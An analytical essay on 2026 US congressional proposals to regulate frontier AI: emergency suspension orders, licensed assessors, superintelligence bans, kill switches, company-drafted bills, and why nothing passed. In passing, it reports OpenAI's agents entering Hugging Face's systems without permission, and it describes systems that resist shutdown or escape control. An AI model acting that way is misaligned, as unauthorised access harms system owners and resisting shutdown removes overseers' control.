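The power to suspend a model has no such delay. An order would take effect as soon as the developer received it, and would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. Violating it could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. The developer could ask for a hearing within the department, but a court could lift a provisional order only on constitutional grounds.

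How often the Secretary could use this power depends on the word "imminent", which the Act defines as "present or impending". A catastrophic risk is by definition foreseeable. A model that gives real help with a pathogen arguably presents that risk as soon as someone can use it, so the Secretary might not need evidence of a plot. A company would surely argue that "imminent" requires more than that.

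The Act would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from conflicting orders but leave the decision to one political appointee. If the Secretary refused to act, the President's main recourse would be to instruct or replace the Secretary.

### Licensing the assessor

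Altman's 2023 proposal would have required developers to get permission before building or releasing a powerful model. The FRONTIER Act would instead require IVOs to be licensed. If the government revoked an IVO's licence, the developer that had hired it would have to hire another IVO, but the developer's models would stay on the market. An IVO could not stop a release. If it found that a model's safeguards were inadequate and that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary.

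To get a licence, an applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete, or if models the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. In the second case, the IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had found the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer ignored.

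Fathom, which campaigns for this kind of verification, argues that the Act "does not freeze a single testing method into statute". Competing IVOs could improve their methods, and the government could remove unreliable ones. This flexibility is an advantage because tests in this field go out of date quickly. Private assessors could also pay higher salaries than a government agency, which partly answers Blumenthal's doubts about whether a regulator could attract experts.

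But licensing IVOs raises the same central difficulty as licensing models, which is that nobody knows what a safe model must do. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that every element of the applicant's plan was "adequate to ensure" acceptable mitigation. Officials would need much the same knowledge to approve a plan of tests as to approve a model. Kalkar and colleagues propose starting more modestly, with officials checking an assessor's expertise and quality controls now and requiring validated methods as researchers develop them. They also propose accepting "insufficient evidence" as an official finding, so that a company could not improve its result by withholding information. The FRONTIER Act goes part of the way by requiring IVOs to describe any material limits on their access.

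### Who chooses and pays

Under the Act, each very large developer would hire its own IVO. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to how banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that did not get a top rating from one agency could go to another. Ratings stopped reflecting the real risk, and investors who relied on them lost heavily when the housing market collapsed.

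The Act has some defences against this. The Under Secretary would receive each report at the same time as the developer, so a company could not quietly suppress a bad one. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to check an earlier finding. For the annual compliance audit of large developers, the Act forbids both financial interests between auditor and client and payment that depends on the result. For IVOs, it leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules to regulations.

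IVOs might be even harder to keep independent than credit rating agencies were. Very few companies have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent $10 billion on AI within three years, so losing one client could ruin an IVO. The Act also protects licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and could not win if the IVO had followed the rules. This immunity may be necessary to persuade anyone to become an IVO, since a single verdict could exceed an IVO's entire worth, but it also means that a careless IVO would risk little beyond its licence.

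Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and that an independent administrator choose, assign and pay the assessors. Their main model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies and collects fees from those companies. They also cite the fees that drug makers pay the FDA, but this example supports their case only in part, because dependence on industry fees is one reason people worry about capture at the FDA. A common fund would still remove the most direct pressure on assessors, since no company could punish an assessor by taking its business elsewhere.

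Some conflicts of interest are not financial. The pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps with the companies' staff, and many people in both groups know each other and think about AI risk in similar ways. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to withdraw from a case if they or their immediate family own shares in the company. They would also bar IVOs from selling advice to the firms they assess. Anthropic has partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to create an evaluation practice, which raises the same concern about independence. An assessor that a developer helped set up would have difficulty showing that it was independent of the industry.

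They also object that bills like this one focus on catastrophe and on the companies that build models, when most organisations need to know how a product will work in their own setting. An employer that screens job applicants with a model would learn little from a test for bioweapons. This is a good reason to have other laws as well, but the FRONTIER Act was never meant to cover hiring.

### State laws and Trahan's revisions

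Lori Trahan's office says the Act's preemption clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The Act's audit and registration rules closely resemble those in the Illinois law, and both let a developer require the auditor to read documents on its premises. If Congress passed the Act, it would therefore replace a state law with a federal version of many of the same duties. The clause bars states from enforcing "new substantive obligations", which leaves some doubt about whether it covers laws already in force.

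The clause would also stop states from requiring a developer to obtain any "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" to train or release a model, if the requirement concerned catastrophic risk. No state could then license frontier developers on those grounds, and the federal government would not license them either.

Trahan was revising the bill in November, according to Politico reporting summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also widen the duty to report incidents, and require companies to disclose recursive self-improvement (using AI to build new models with little human involvement) and submit to audits of it. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

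The first change would nearly reverse the preemption clause. Developers would have to meet the federal standard anyway, so displacing weaker state laws would save them little, and any state could still enact something stricter. That would undo the "single, clear national standard" that Trahan herself had promised in July. The rules on recursive self-improvement would add a specific test for how much of a company's research its models do, which the current text lacks, although it covers internal use of models. Kokotajlo had told senators in September that outsiders could not judge whether companies were slowing down without such data.

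### A duty of care in the Senate

Senate Majority Leader John Thune of South Dakota was meanwhile working with Cruz and Klobuchar to revise a bill he and Klobuchar had introduced in 2023, WLRN reported. The revised bill would place a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design those models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*.

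Under the proposal under discussion in Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could ask a company to prove that it was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. These powers would make the duty more useful than ordinary negligence law, under which a court usually considers a company's care only after someone has been harmed. Officials could also challenge a weak industry custom before it caused a disaster. But Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable", and California's SB 1047, which relied on a similar standard, drew heavy opposition.

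The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of unsafe models, but they had not settled what role federal courts would play. If officials had to persuade a judge before blocking a model, the company could probably release it while the case went on, whereas the model would stay off the market if the company had to challenge an order afterwards. Cruz had attacked "prior approval" in 2025. Under this draft, a developer could release a model without approval unless the government intervened, but a power to block releases goes well beyond the voluntary guidance he had criticised then.

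The senators had published no text by mid-September, and the main dispute was over who would run the tests, according to Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Cantwell, who also contributed to the talks, took a similar position at her July hearing. The proposal would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

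Another Senate bill would create an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before their release, which would give officials time to look for dangers. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, they might first learn about a smaller developer's model on the day it came out. Access alone would not let the board stop a release.

### Lawsuits, standards and reports

Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages from March 2026, relies mainly on liability and covers many everyday harms that the bills on catastrophic risk leave out. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), people could sue developers for financial loss, damage to reputation and psychological anguish as well as physical injury. If a product's design was "manifestly unreasonable", they would not have to prove that a better design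 existed. The draft would also impose a duty of care for chatbots and repeal Section 230 after two years. It would override some state AI laws but let states give people greater protection.

Two other proposals deal with hacking by AI agents. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, and Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act. Crowell & Moring says both would let victims sue the companies that develop or operate the agents. Including operators matters because product-liability law might not cover agents that a company uses but does not sell.

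Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would have NIST lead a process for testing and verifying models, and would prohibit software designed to bypass their safety controls. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would have NIST write guidelines on how organisations should track AI agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. These guidelines could help careful companies, but reckless companies could ignore them unless another law made them binding.

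Cantwell published a framework on catastrophic risks in October, the same day a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Crowell & Moring reports that her framework would require developers to promptly disclose loss of control over agents, failures of critical safeguards and unsafe recursive self-improvement. Companies would therefore have to report some dangers before they caused any injury.

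### Bans and definitions of superintelligence

Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed the most restrictive bill. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency could protect the public. Published descriptions do not make clear whether the permanent ban would cover development or only release. WLRN, citing the sponsors' announcement, says it covers both development and deployment, but Crowell & Moring mentions only release. A ban on release alone would let a company build a superintelligent system and use it internally, so it would offer little protection against the system escaping.

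The descriptions of superintelligence also differ. The sponsors' summary, which WLRN quotes, covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the US government. Crowell & Moring lists other criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured computers without permission, and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. The summary appeared before the sponsors introduced the bill, so they may have changed the definition.

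The ban's scope depends on which definition applies. Under the summary, a system that only matched people would count as superintelligent, although most people would call that AGI. If meeting any one of the law firm's criteria were enough, the ban could be much wider and might apply to models that companies were using in 2026. OpenAI's agents had already entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, and programmers were already using AI to speed up AI research. If a system had to meet every criterion, the ban would be much narrower, and a company could avoid it by ensuring its model failed one.

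A definition based on human performance is hard to enforce because a model may be far better than people at mathematics and worse at something a child can do. A definition based on the power to overthrow a government describes the danger more directly, as the British bill to ban superintelligence also tries to do, but nobody could safely test for that power fully. The behavioural criteria in Crowell & Moring's list are the easiest to test, but also the most likely to include systems that nobody would call superintelligent.

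Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the ban, also planned a bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until the government had put safeguards in place. Employees who deployed unauthorised systems or disabled technical safeguards would face criminal penalties. If "unauthorised" means without an official's permission, this is one of the few 2026 proposals that would license models. Licensing would also fit the agency Khanna wanted, which he compared to the regulators of nuclear energy and aircraft. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic senator-elect from Michigan, proposed an independent safety agency and a ban on both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement.

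A ban on recursive self-improvement avoids the need to define superintelligence, but it needs its own threshold, because even an AI system that corrects a programmer's code helps in a small way to build the next model. Congress would have to specify how much of the work AI could do before the ban applied, and inspectors would need access to a company's research to measure that share.

### Kill switches

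Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies that develop advanced AI to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down, which could include cutting off users' access. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents. Russell had asked the Senate for a kill switch in 2023, but Lieu justified the bill by citing the conduct of OpenAI's agents, so there is better evidence that this incident prompted the bill than that Russell's testimony did.

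The two emergency powers may conflict. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act on a risk, whereas the kill-switch bill concerns an incident that has already happened. Both might apply during a continuing attack, which has already done damage and threatens more. If Congress passed both bills as written, a company could argue that an order from Homeland Security was invalid, because the FRONTIER Act would make Commerce's procedure the only one for imminent catastrophic risks. A shutdown order would also do little about an open model after thousands of people had downloaded its weights.

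### What the companies proposed

Anthropic privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress, based on a policy framework it had published in June. The framework's rules would apply to companies that develop very large models and either have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each developer regularly and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

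A developer can meet Anthropic's threshold through either revenue or spending, so it would cover a laboratory that spends $2 billion in a year on training very large models but has nothing to sell yet. Under the FRONTIER Act, that laboratory would not have to undergo an annual audit or publish a safety framework, because the large developer tier requires more than $50 million in revenue as well as heavy spending. Anthropic's version is better on this point, since a lack of customers does not make a developer's model safer. It also protects whistleblowers, as William Saunders asked Congress to do in 2024, while the FRONTIER Act has no such provision.

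Anthropic's draft would make it harder to stop a model. The danger would have to be foreseeable and near-term, come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures but also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents the laboratories had disclosed came close to that level of harm. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The draft would also override some state laws on the same subjects.

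In 2023 Dario Amodei asked the Senate to require every new model to pass rigorous tests before release. The draft from his company, Anthropic, would require testing, but a model that failed could still go on sale unless a judge intervened. One defense of the change is that no test is yet reliable enough to decide by itself, which Amodei partly admitted in 2023. Anthropic also has an obvious commercial reason to want officials to prove their case in court before they can stop one of its products.

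OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September. This was compatible with Altman's move away from mandatory approval in 2025, because national rules could require reports and audits rather than licences. A large company might also prefer national rules to different laws in several states. Both companies had therefore come to support binding federal rules, but not necessarily a regulator whose permission they would need.

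### The main proposals compared

A dash marks a point that the published summaries of a proposal leave out.

| Proposal | Covered developers | Trigger for stopping a model | Who tests | Who can stop a model | Penalty | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger firms | Imminent catastrophic risk | Developers; licensed IVOs assess the largest | Secretary of Commerce | Up to $1 million a day for most violations; $10 million a day and prison for defying an order | Overrides rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
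| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Makers of the most advanced models | An unsafe model | In dispute; government auditors could test | The government, with a role for courts | – | Overrides rules on some risks |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Makers of advanced AI | Superintelligence; all advanced development until an agency exists | – | The statute itself | – | – |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Makers of advanced AI | A catastrophic incident | – | Secretary of Homeland Security | – | – |
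| Anthropic's draft | Makers of very large models with high AI revenue or spending | A near-term risk of mass harm | Developers and registered evaluators | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | – | Overrides some rules on disclosure, evaluation and incidents |

### One model under three bills

In the earlier example, a company trains a new model from January to May, learns in July that it gives real help with making a pathogen, and plans to release it in September. The company counts as a very large developer.

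Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would not have to report this finding as an incident, because nobody has stolen the model, lost control of it or come to harm. The company's IVO could still discover the finding in internal records, which it has a right to see. If the IVO decided that an earlier favourable report was no longer valid, it would have seven days to notify the government. It would have to refer the model for an emergency order only if it judged both that the danger was imminent and that the safeguards failed the cost-benefit test. An IVO that gave enough weight to the model's medical uses might decide that the safeguards passed.

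The Secretary could act without waiting for a referral. If a provisional order reached the company on 20 August, it would last until 4 October at the latest. A final order on 1 October would keep the model off the market until 30 December, and the Secretary could renew it with a new finding. If no one issued an order, the company could release the model in September, as long as it published its risk assessment by the day of release. It could redact details from the assessment that might help someone misuse the model.

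The AI Kill Switch Act would let a company release a model as long as the company could shut it down. Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a catastrophic attack, but if the attacker had already used the model's instructions to spread a disease, shutting down the model would not contain the outbreak.

If the Sanders–Casar pause had been in force in January, the company could not have trained the model. If the pause had ended and the new agency already existed, the permanent ban might not apply, because the criteria for superintelligence that WLRN and Crowell & Moring report do not include helping to make a pathogen. In that case, the company could release the model unless the agency had its own rule against it.

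## Why no federal bill had passed by December 2026

Congress had passed none of these bills by 4 December 2026, although members of both parties had called for action all autumn. Some obstacles, such as the dispute over state laws, predated the attack on Hugging Face. Others, such as the election recess, lasted only a few weeks.

### The White House framework of March 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House published recommendations for AI legislation, which President Trump had ordered the previous December. He wanted Congress to override state laws that "impose undue burdens" and adopt a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) adds that he wanted to shield developers from lawsuits and avoid creating a new rulemaking agency. International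 competition was part of the case for overriding state laws. Reed Smith's *Decoding the 2026 White House AI Blueprint* quotes the stated aim as "global AI dominance".

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a modest request of Congress on frontier models. It asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have both the technical capacity to understand these models and plans to deal with any concerns, partly by consulting the developers. An agency could do all of that without testing a model or delaying its release.

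Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so they needed at least seven votes from the Democratic caucus to end debate on a bill. Under the White House framework, those senators would have had to give up state laws, some of them signed by Democratic governors, for a lighter federal standard. For this reason, EDUCAUSE expected child safety provisions to move faster than preemption (*White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework*, 2026).

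Republicans also disagreed among themselves. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) called Marsha Blackburn's draft bill the clearest example of how the framework could become law. But her draft relied mainly on lawsuits against developers, which fit poorly with Trump's wish to protect them from lawsuits.

In June Trump signed an order suggesting that companies let the government review new models for 30 days before release. Even this met resistance inside his administration, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. The day after the signing, Sam Altman toured Capitol Hill to promote OpenAI's own plan, which included mandatory model review. When a reporter asked Maria Cantwell whether Congress could pass something in 2026, she answered, "It's June." Semafor also reported that many Democrats preferred to wait until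 after the election, when they might have more control over the result.

### Requests for a vote in September

A week after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on their 2025 testing bill, which had been with Cruz's Commerce Committee for almost a year. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before it left for a six-week recess. CBS News reported that some House Democrats asked him to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards.

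The Senate stayed two weeks longer. Its quickest route was unanimous consent, under which a bill passes if no senator objects. John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican who had doubted in 2023 that Congress was ready to legislate, tried this on 16 September with a bill requiring advanced models to have a kill switch controlled by the company. He had told Everett and Gold for *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election, and probably also in the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress.

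Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he feared an open-ended mandate would cover search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. A compute threshold like the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would address Paul's worry about scope by exempting almost every maker of such software. But under unanimous consent, a single senator can block a bill without proposing a better one.

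The talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had looked more promising. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September, and that Cruz and Klobuchar said their committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated that they did not yet have bipartisan agreement.

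Mark Warner gave one reason why a Democrat might hesitate to support the Cruz–Klobuchar bill. In an interview in The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*, he called it "well-intentioned" but said much of it concerned reports after an incident, and Congress could not risk waiting for one. The draft that Reuters had described that month went further, with government audits and possibly a power to block a release. Warner may have seen a different version, because the senators were still revising the text.

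### Cruz's objection to the AI Safety Board

On 29 September Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass his bill, which would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The bill was so new that it had no number. He said he had "pared down" the request as far as possible, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Cruz objected, which was enough to block the request.

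Cruz said he shared the safety concerns and was still working on a bill about catastrophic risk. He thought Warner's bill gave too much authority to the board and the department, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also said federal standards had to deal with the growing patchwork of state laws. He described an economic and ideological race with China over AI, and warned Congress not to legislate "hastily or in a closed manner".

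His complaint about haste was reasonable for a bill without a number, but it would have been more convincing had his committee acted on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which it had held for a year. His own negotiations were also private, although a committee would have debated the result in public. He and Warner had a real disagreement about the role of judges, since a dangerous model might stay on the market while a court decided.

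Cruz's point about state laws probably mattered most to the bargaining. Republicans wanted preemption and Democrats wanted safety standards, so a bill could give each party something. If Cruz had let the safety standards pass alone, Republicans would have lost much of their leverage.

Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, argued against leaving safety to the companies. He asked whether firms heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" (first sales of shares to the public) would regulate themselves when they could maximise the value of the offering instead. His argument applies even to careful executives, because they too have to answer to investors. It is a weaker reply to Cruz, who said he also wanted a law.

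The next day Cruz also blocked a bill by Blackburn, a fellow Republican, to let people sue over AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). That bill did not concern frontier developers or catastrophe, so neither party loyalty nor doubts about extreme risk can explain both objections.

Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner promised to keep pushing the bill but expected Congress to be away until after the election on 3 November. Two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, had just passed the Senate, so there was still time to pass a bill that nobody opposed.

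### The accord signed the same day

Trump hosted technology executives for lunch at the White House while the Senate was declining to consider Warner's bill. Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with him, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, with internal and outside auditors. Roll Call reported that it also says "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

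Trump's case was mainly economic. He said he would "never stifle" a technology that would be bigger than the industrial revolution, according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*. He said the United States was ahead of China in a race with no "second place", and that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation. When reporters asked why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

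Existing law lets the government punish some crimes, but the FBI cannot make a company test a model before a crime happens. Warner's complaint about acting only after an incident therefore applies more strongly to Trump's position than to the Cruz–Klobuchar draft. Schumer had said the meeting would be "an utter failure" if it did not produce "real guardrails", according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*. The accord named some sensible guardrails, but a company could abandon them without breaking the law.

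Cruz objected before the White House released the text of the accord, so the accord did not cause that day's failure in the Senate, but it may have made later action less likely. Leaving the lunch, Johnson praised the industry's "statement of principles" and promised further deliberation, but did not commit to any legislation.

### How much each obstacle explains

Trump never had to veto a bill on frontier models because none reached him, but his opposition mattered earlier in the process. A Speaker can keep almost any bill off the House floor, and AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* reported in mid-September that Johnson "largely deferred to the White House". The House left without voting on the FRONTIER Act, even though it had three Republican sponsors and the kind of preemption clause that Cruz wanted. This suggests that White House opposition mattered, but it is not conclusive, because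 the bill was long and complicated and its sponsors had introduced it only in July. Trump also might not have vetoed every proposal, since he had earlier said he favoured kill switches, according to Hindustan Times.

Disagreement over preempting state laws is the best-documented obstacle to a bill in the Senate. Trump asked for preemption in March, Cruz cited the lack of it in September, and Lori Trahan's November revisions would have removed most of it from the FRONTIER Act. On 4 December, AP reported that lawmakers still had not agreed on the issue. By then it was harder to settle because California, New York and Illinois all had laws that a federal bill might displace.

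Cruz was unusually powerful because the Hawley–Blumenthal bill fell under his committee's jurisdiction, and only he, as chairman, could schedule a committee vote on it. At the same time, he was negotiating a rival bill and objecting to a third on the floor, though any senator could have made that objection.

The calendar explains why nothing passed between mid-September and the election, but it is a much weaker explanation for November or for the previous year, when the testing bill sat in committee. After the election, members pressed for tighter limits on chip exports to China in the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues report that Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, both supported the idea, so late-session lawmaking was possible when the leaders of both parties wanted it. Many Democrats also had less reason to compromise with Cruz on AI safety in December,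 since their party would run his committee in January.

Lobbying is the hardest obstacle to measure. According to Common Dreams' *Hakeem Jeffries Pilloried for Putting Pro-Industry Democrats on AI Policy Task Force* (2025), the New York Times reported that major AI companies had set aside more than $200 million to defeat politicians they considered hostile to AI. That spending could discourage a member from sponsoring a strict bill, but nobody has published evidence that it stopped any particular bill. The companies also lobbied for a federal law. Semafor described them as impatient with Congress over state rules, and OpenAI wanted federal law to build on state measures such as the Illinois audit requirement. Nvidia could influence policy more directly because Trump took advice from its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had played down the danger of runaway AI.

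Members also disagreed about which danger to regulate. Warner told Reuters that talk of human extinction was "over the top", but he feared that swarms of agents might take over a bank, a water system or a hospital. Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Hawley wanted companies to pay for the damage their agents caused. These disagreements took up time and split support among many bills. They probably did not decide the outcome on 29 September, because Cruz and Warner both said they wanted a law on the safety of advanced models but disagreed over who should enforce it.

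### Where the race and inevitability came up

Johnson made the race argument most plainly, telling Fox Business Network that there was no need to "hyper-regulate" AI "because we'll lose the race to China", The New Indian Express reported. Cruz and Trump also used this argument, but other Republicans had reasons that did not depend on China. Ralph Norman of South Carolina told Reuters, "I'm for limited government," and Paul's reported objection was about scope and a lack of knowledge. Fear of China also increased support for one kind of regulation, limits on chip exports.

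Nobody in the reported floor exchanges claimed that AI was impossible to stop. Trump came closest when he said "We can't stifle it" at the launch of a government chatbot on 29 September, as Mint reported. Two weeks earlier he had written that AI would "not be stopped" by its opponents during his term, according to Solender. In context, both remarks read more as promises about what he would refuse to do than as predictions.

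Procedure best explains why the two requests for unanimous consent failed. A single objection, for any reason, was enough to block each bill, and the Senate never recorded how the other 99 members would have voted. Procedure explains less about why the leaders of both chambers chose not to schedule a vote. The race argument gave them a public justification, but they also had the president's opposition and an election to consider, so it is difficult to tell how much the argument influenced them. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, offered a simpler explanation. After listing other unfinished business in Congress, including a budget, he asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*.

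### The November election and the polls

On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and, counting two independents, 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Lau and colleagues say voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate" on AI. They cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate.

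The result is a weak basis for a mandate to license models. The question combined AI with data centres, which had become a local issue because of electricity bills and water use. Someone who voted against a data centre near her house would count towards the total even if she had never heard of a frontier model. The result also doesn't show which direction voters favoured, since one who wanted faster development could have given the same answer.

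An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". This is better evidence of unease, but it doesn't show which remedy people favoured. Someone who agrees might want licences, a ban, help for workers who lose their jobs, or more caution from the companies. The poll was also taken the same month that Coxon resigned and the companies called for a slower pace, so some of the concern may fade.

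To measure support for licensing, a pollster would have to ask whether the government should be able to refuse permission to release a model. Half the sample could hear that refusals might delay useful products or help Chinese rivals, and the other half about the dangers. If most people in both groups still supported that power, a legislator could reasonably claim public support for a licence. Respondents should also be able to choose lighter measures, because people who accept a licence when it is the only option may prefer audits or lawsuits.

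### The dispute over a select committee

Before the election, Ted Lieu privately urged Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House. In October, Jeffries, whom his party has since nominated for Speaker, declined to rule this out. In November, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the idea to protect their jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues.

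Senate Democrats had a similar dispute. John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee to bring the discussion into one place and withheld his endorsement in the contest for party leader, WFTV reported. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Schumer, supported a joint committee. Ron Wyden of Oregon wanted to see the details. Cruz said that taking the issue away from existing committees "makes no sense". Schumer won on 1 December without stating his position.

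AI bills fall to several committees, which is a good argument for creating a single one. Testing has gone to the Commerce Committee and liability usually goes to Judiciary, so a bill that combines them needs two chairs to cooperate. But most House select committees, including the one on China that heard from Anthropic in 2025, can investigate a subject but can't send bills to the floor. A new committee of that kind would add more hearings without ending the rivalries between existing committees. Schumer's working group had also tried to coordinate the Senate's work on AI, and it produced a roadmap rather than a law.

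House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. Its chairs are two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican behind the kill-switch bill. The caucus plans to help write bills and to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen. As an informal group, it cannot advance or block bills, but it could help members outside the relevant committees understand an incident before they propose a response.

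### Plans for January 2027

A spokeswoman for Schumer said he was working with incoming chairs on "an ambitious AI agenda" for January. Cantwell will probably take over the Commerce Committee from Cruz, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026). She supports federal testing and would decide which AI bills the committee considers. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* reported that Zoe Lofgren, who is in line to lead the House Science Committee, named AI among her legislative priorities. Trahan may advance her revised FRONTIER Act in the House without Jay Obernolte, its Republican co-author.

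The table shows how many votes Democrats would need from Republicans if every member voted and no Democrat defected.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | At least 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 259 | Up to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

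A testing bill seems able to win four Republican votes in the Senate, since Hawley already sponsors one and Cruz said in November that he hoped for "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". Eleven would be much harder to win against the president's wishes. Owen Daniels of CSET suggested that Democrats align their proposals with the March framework, though he thought this might be hard to reconcile with voters' concerns. Trump might sign a bill that included his version of preemption, but many Democrats would then have to vote to weaken their own states' laws. Democrats will have more state laws to protect if they use their new control of six state governments to pass them.
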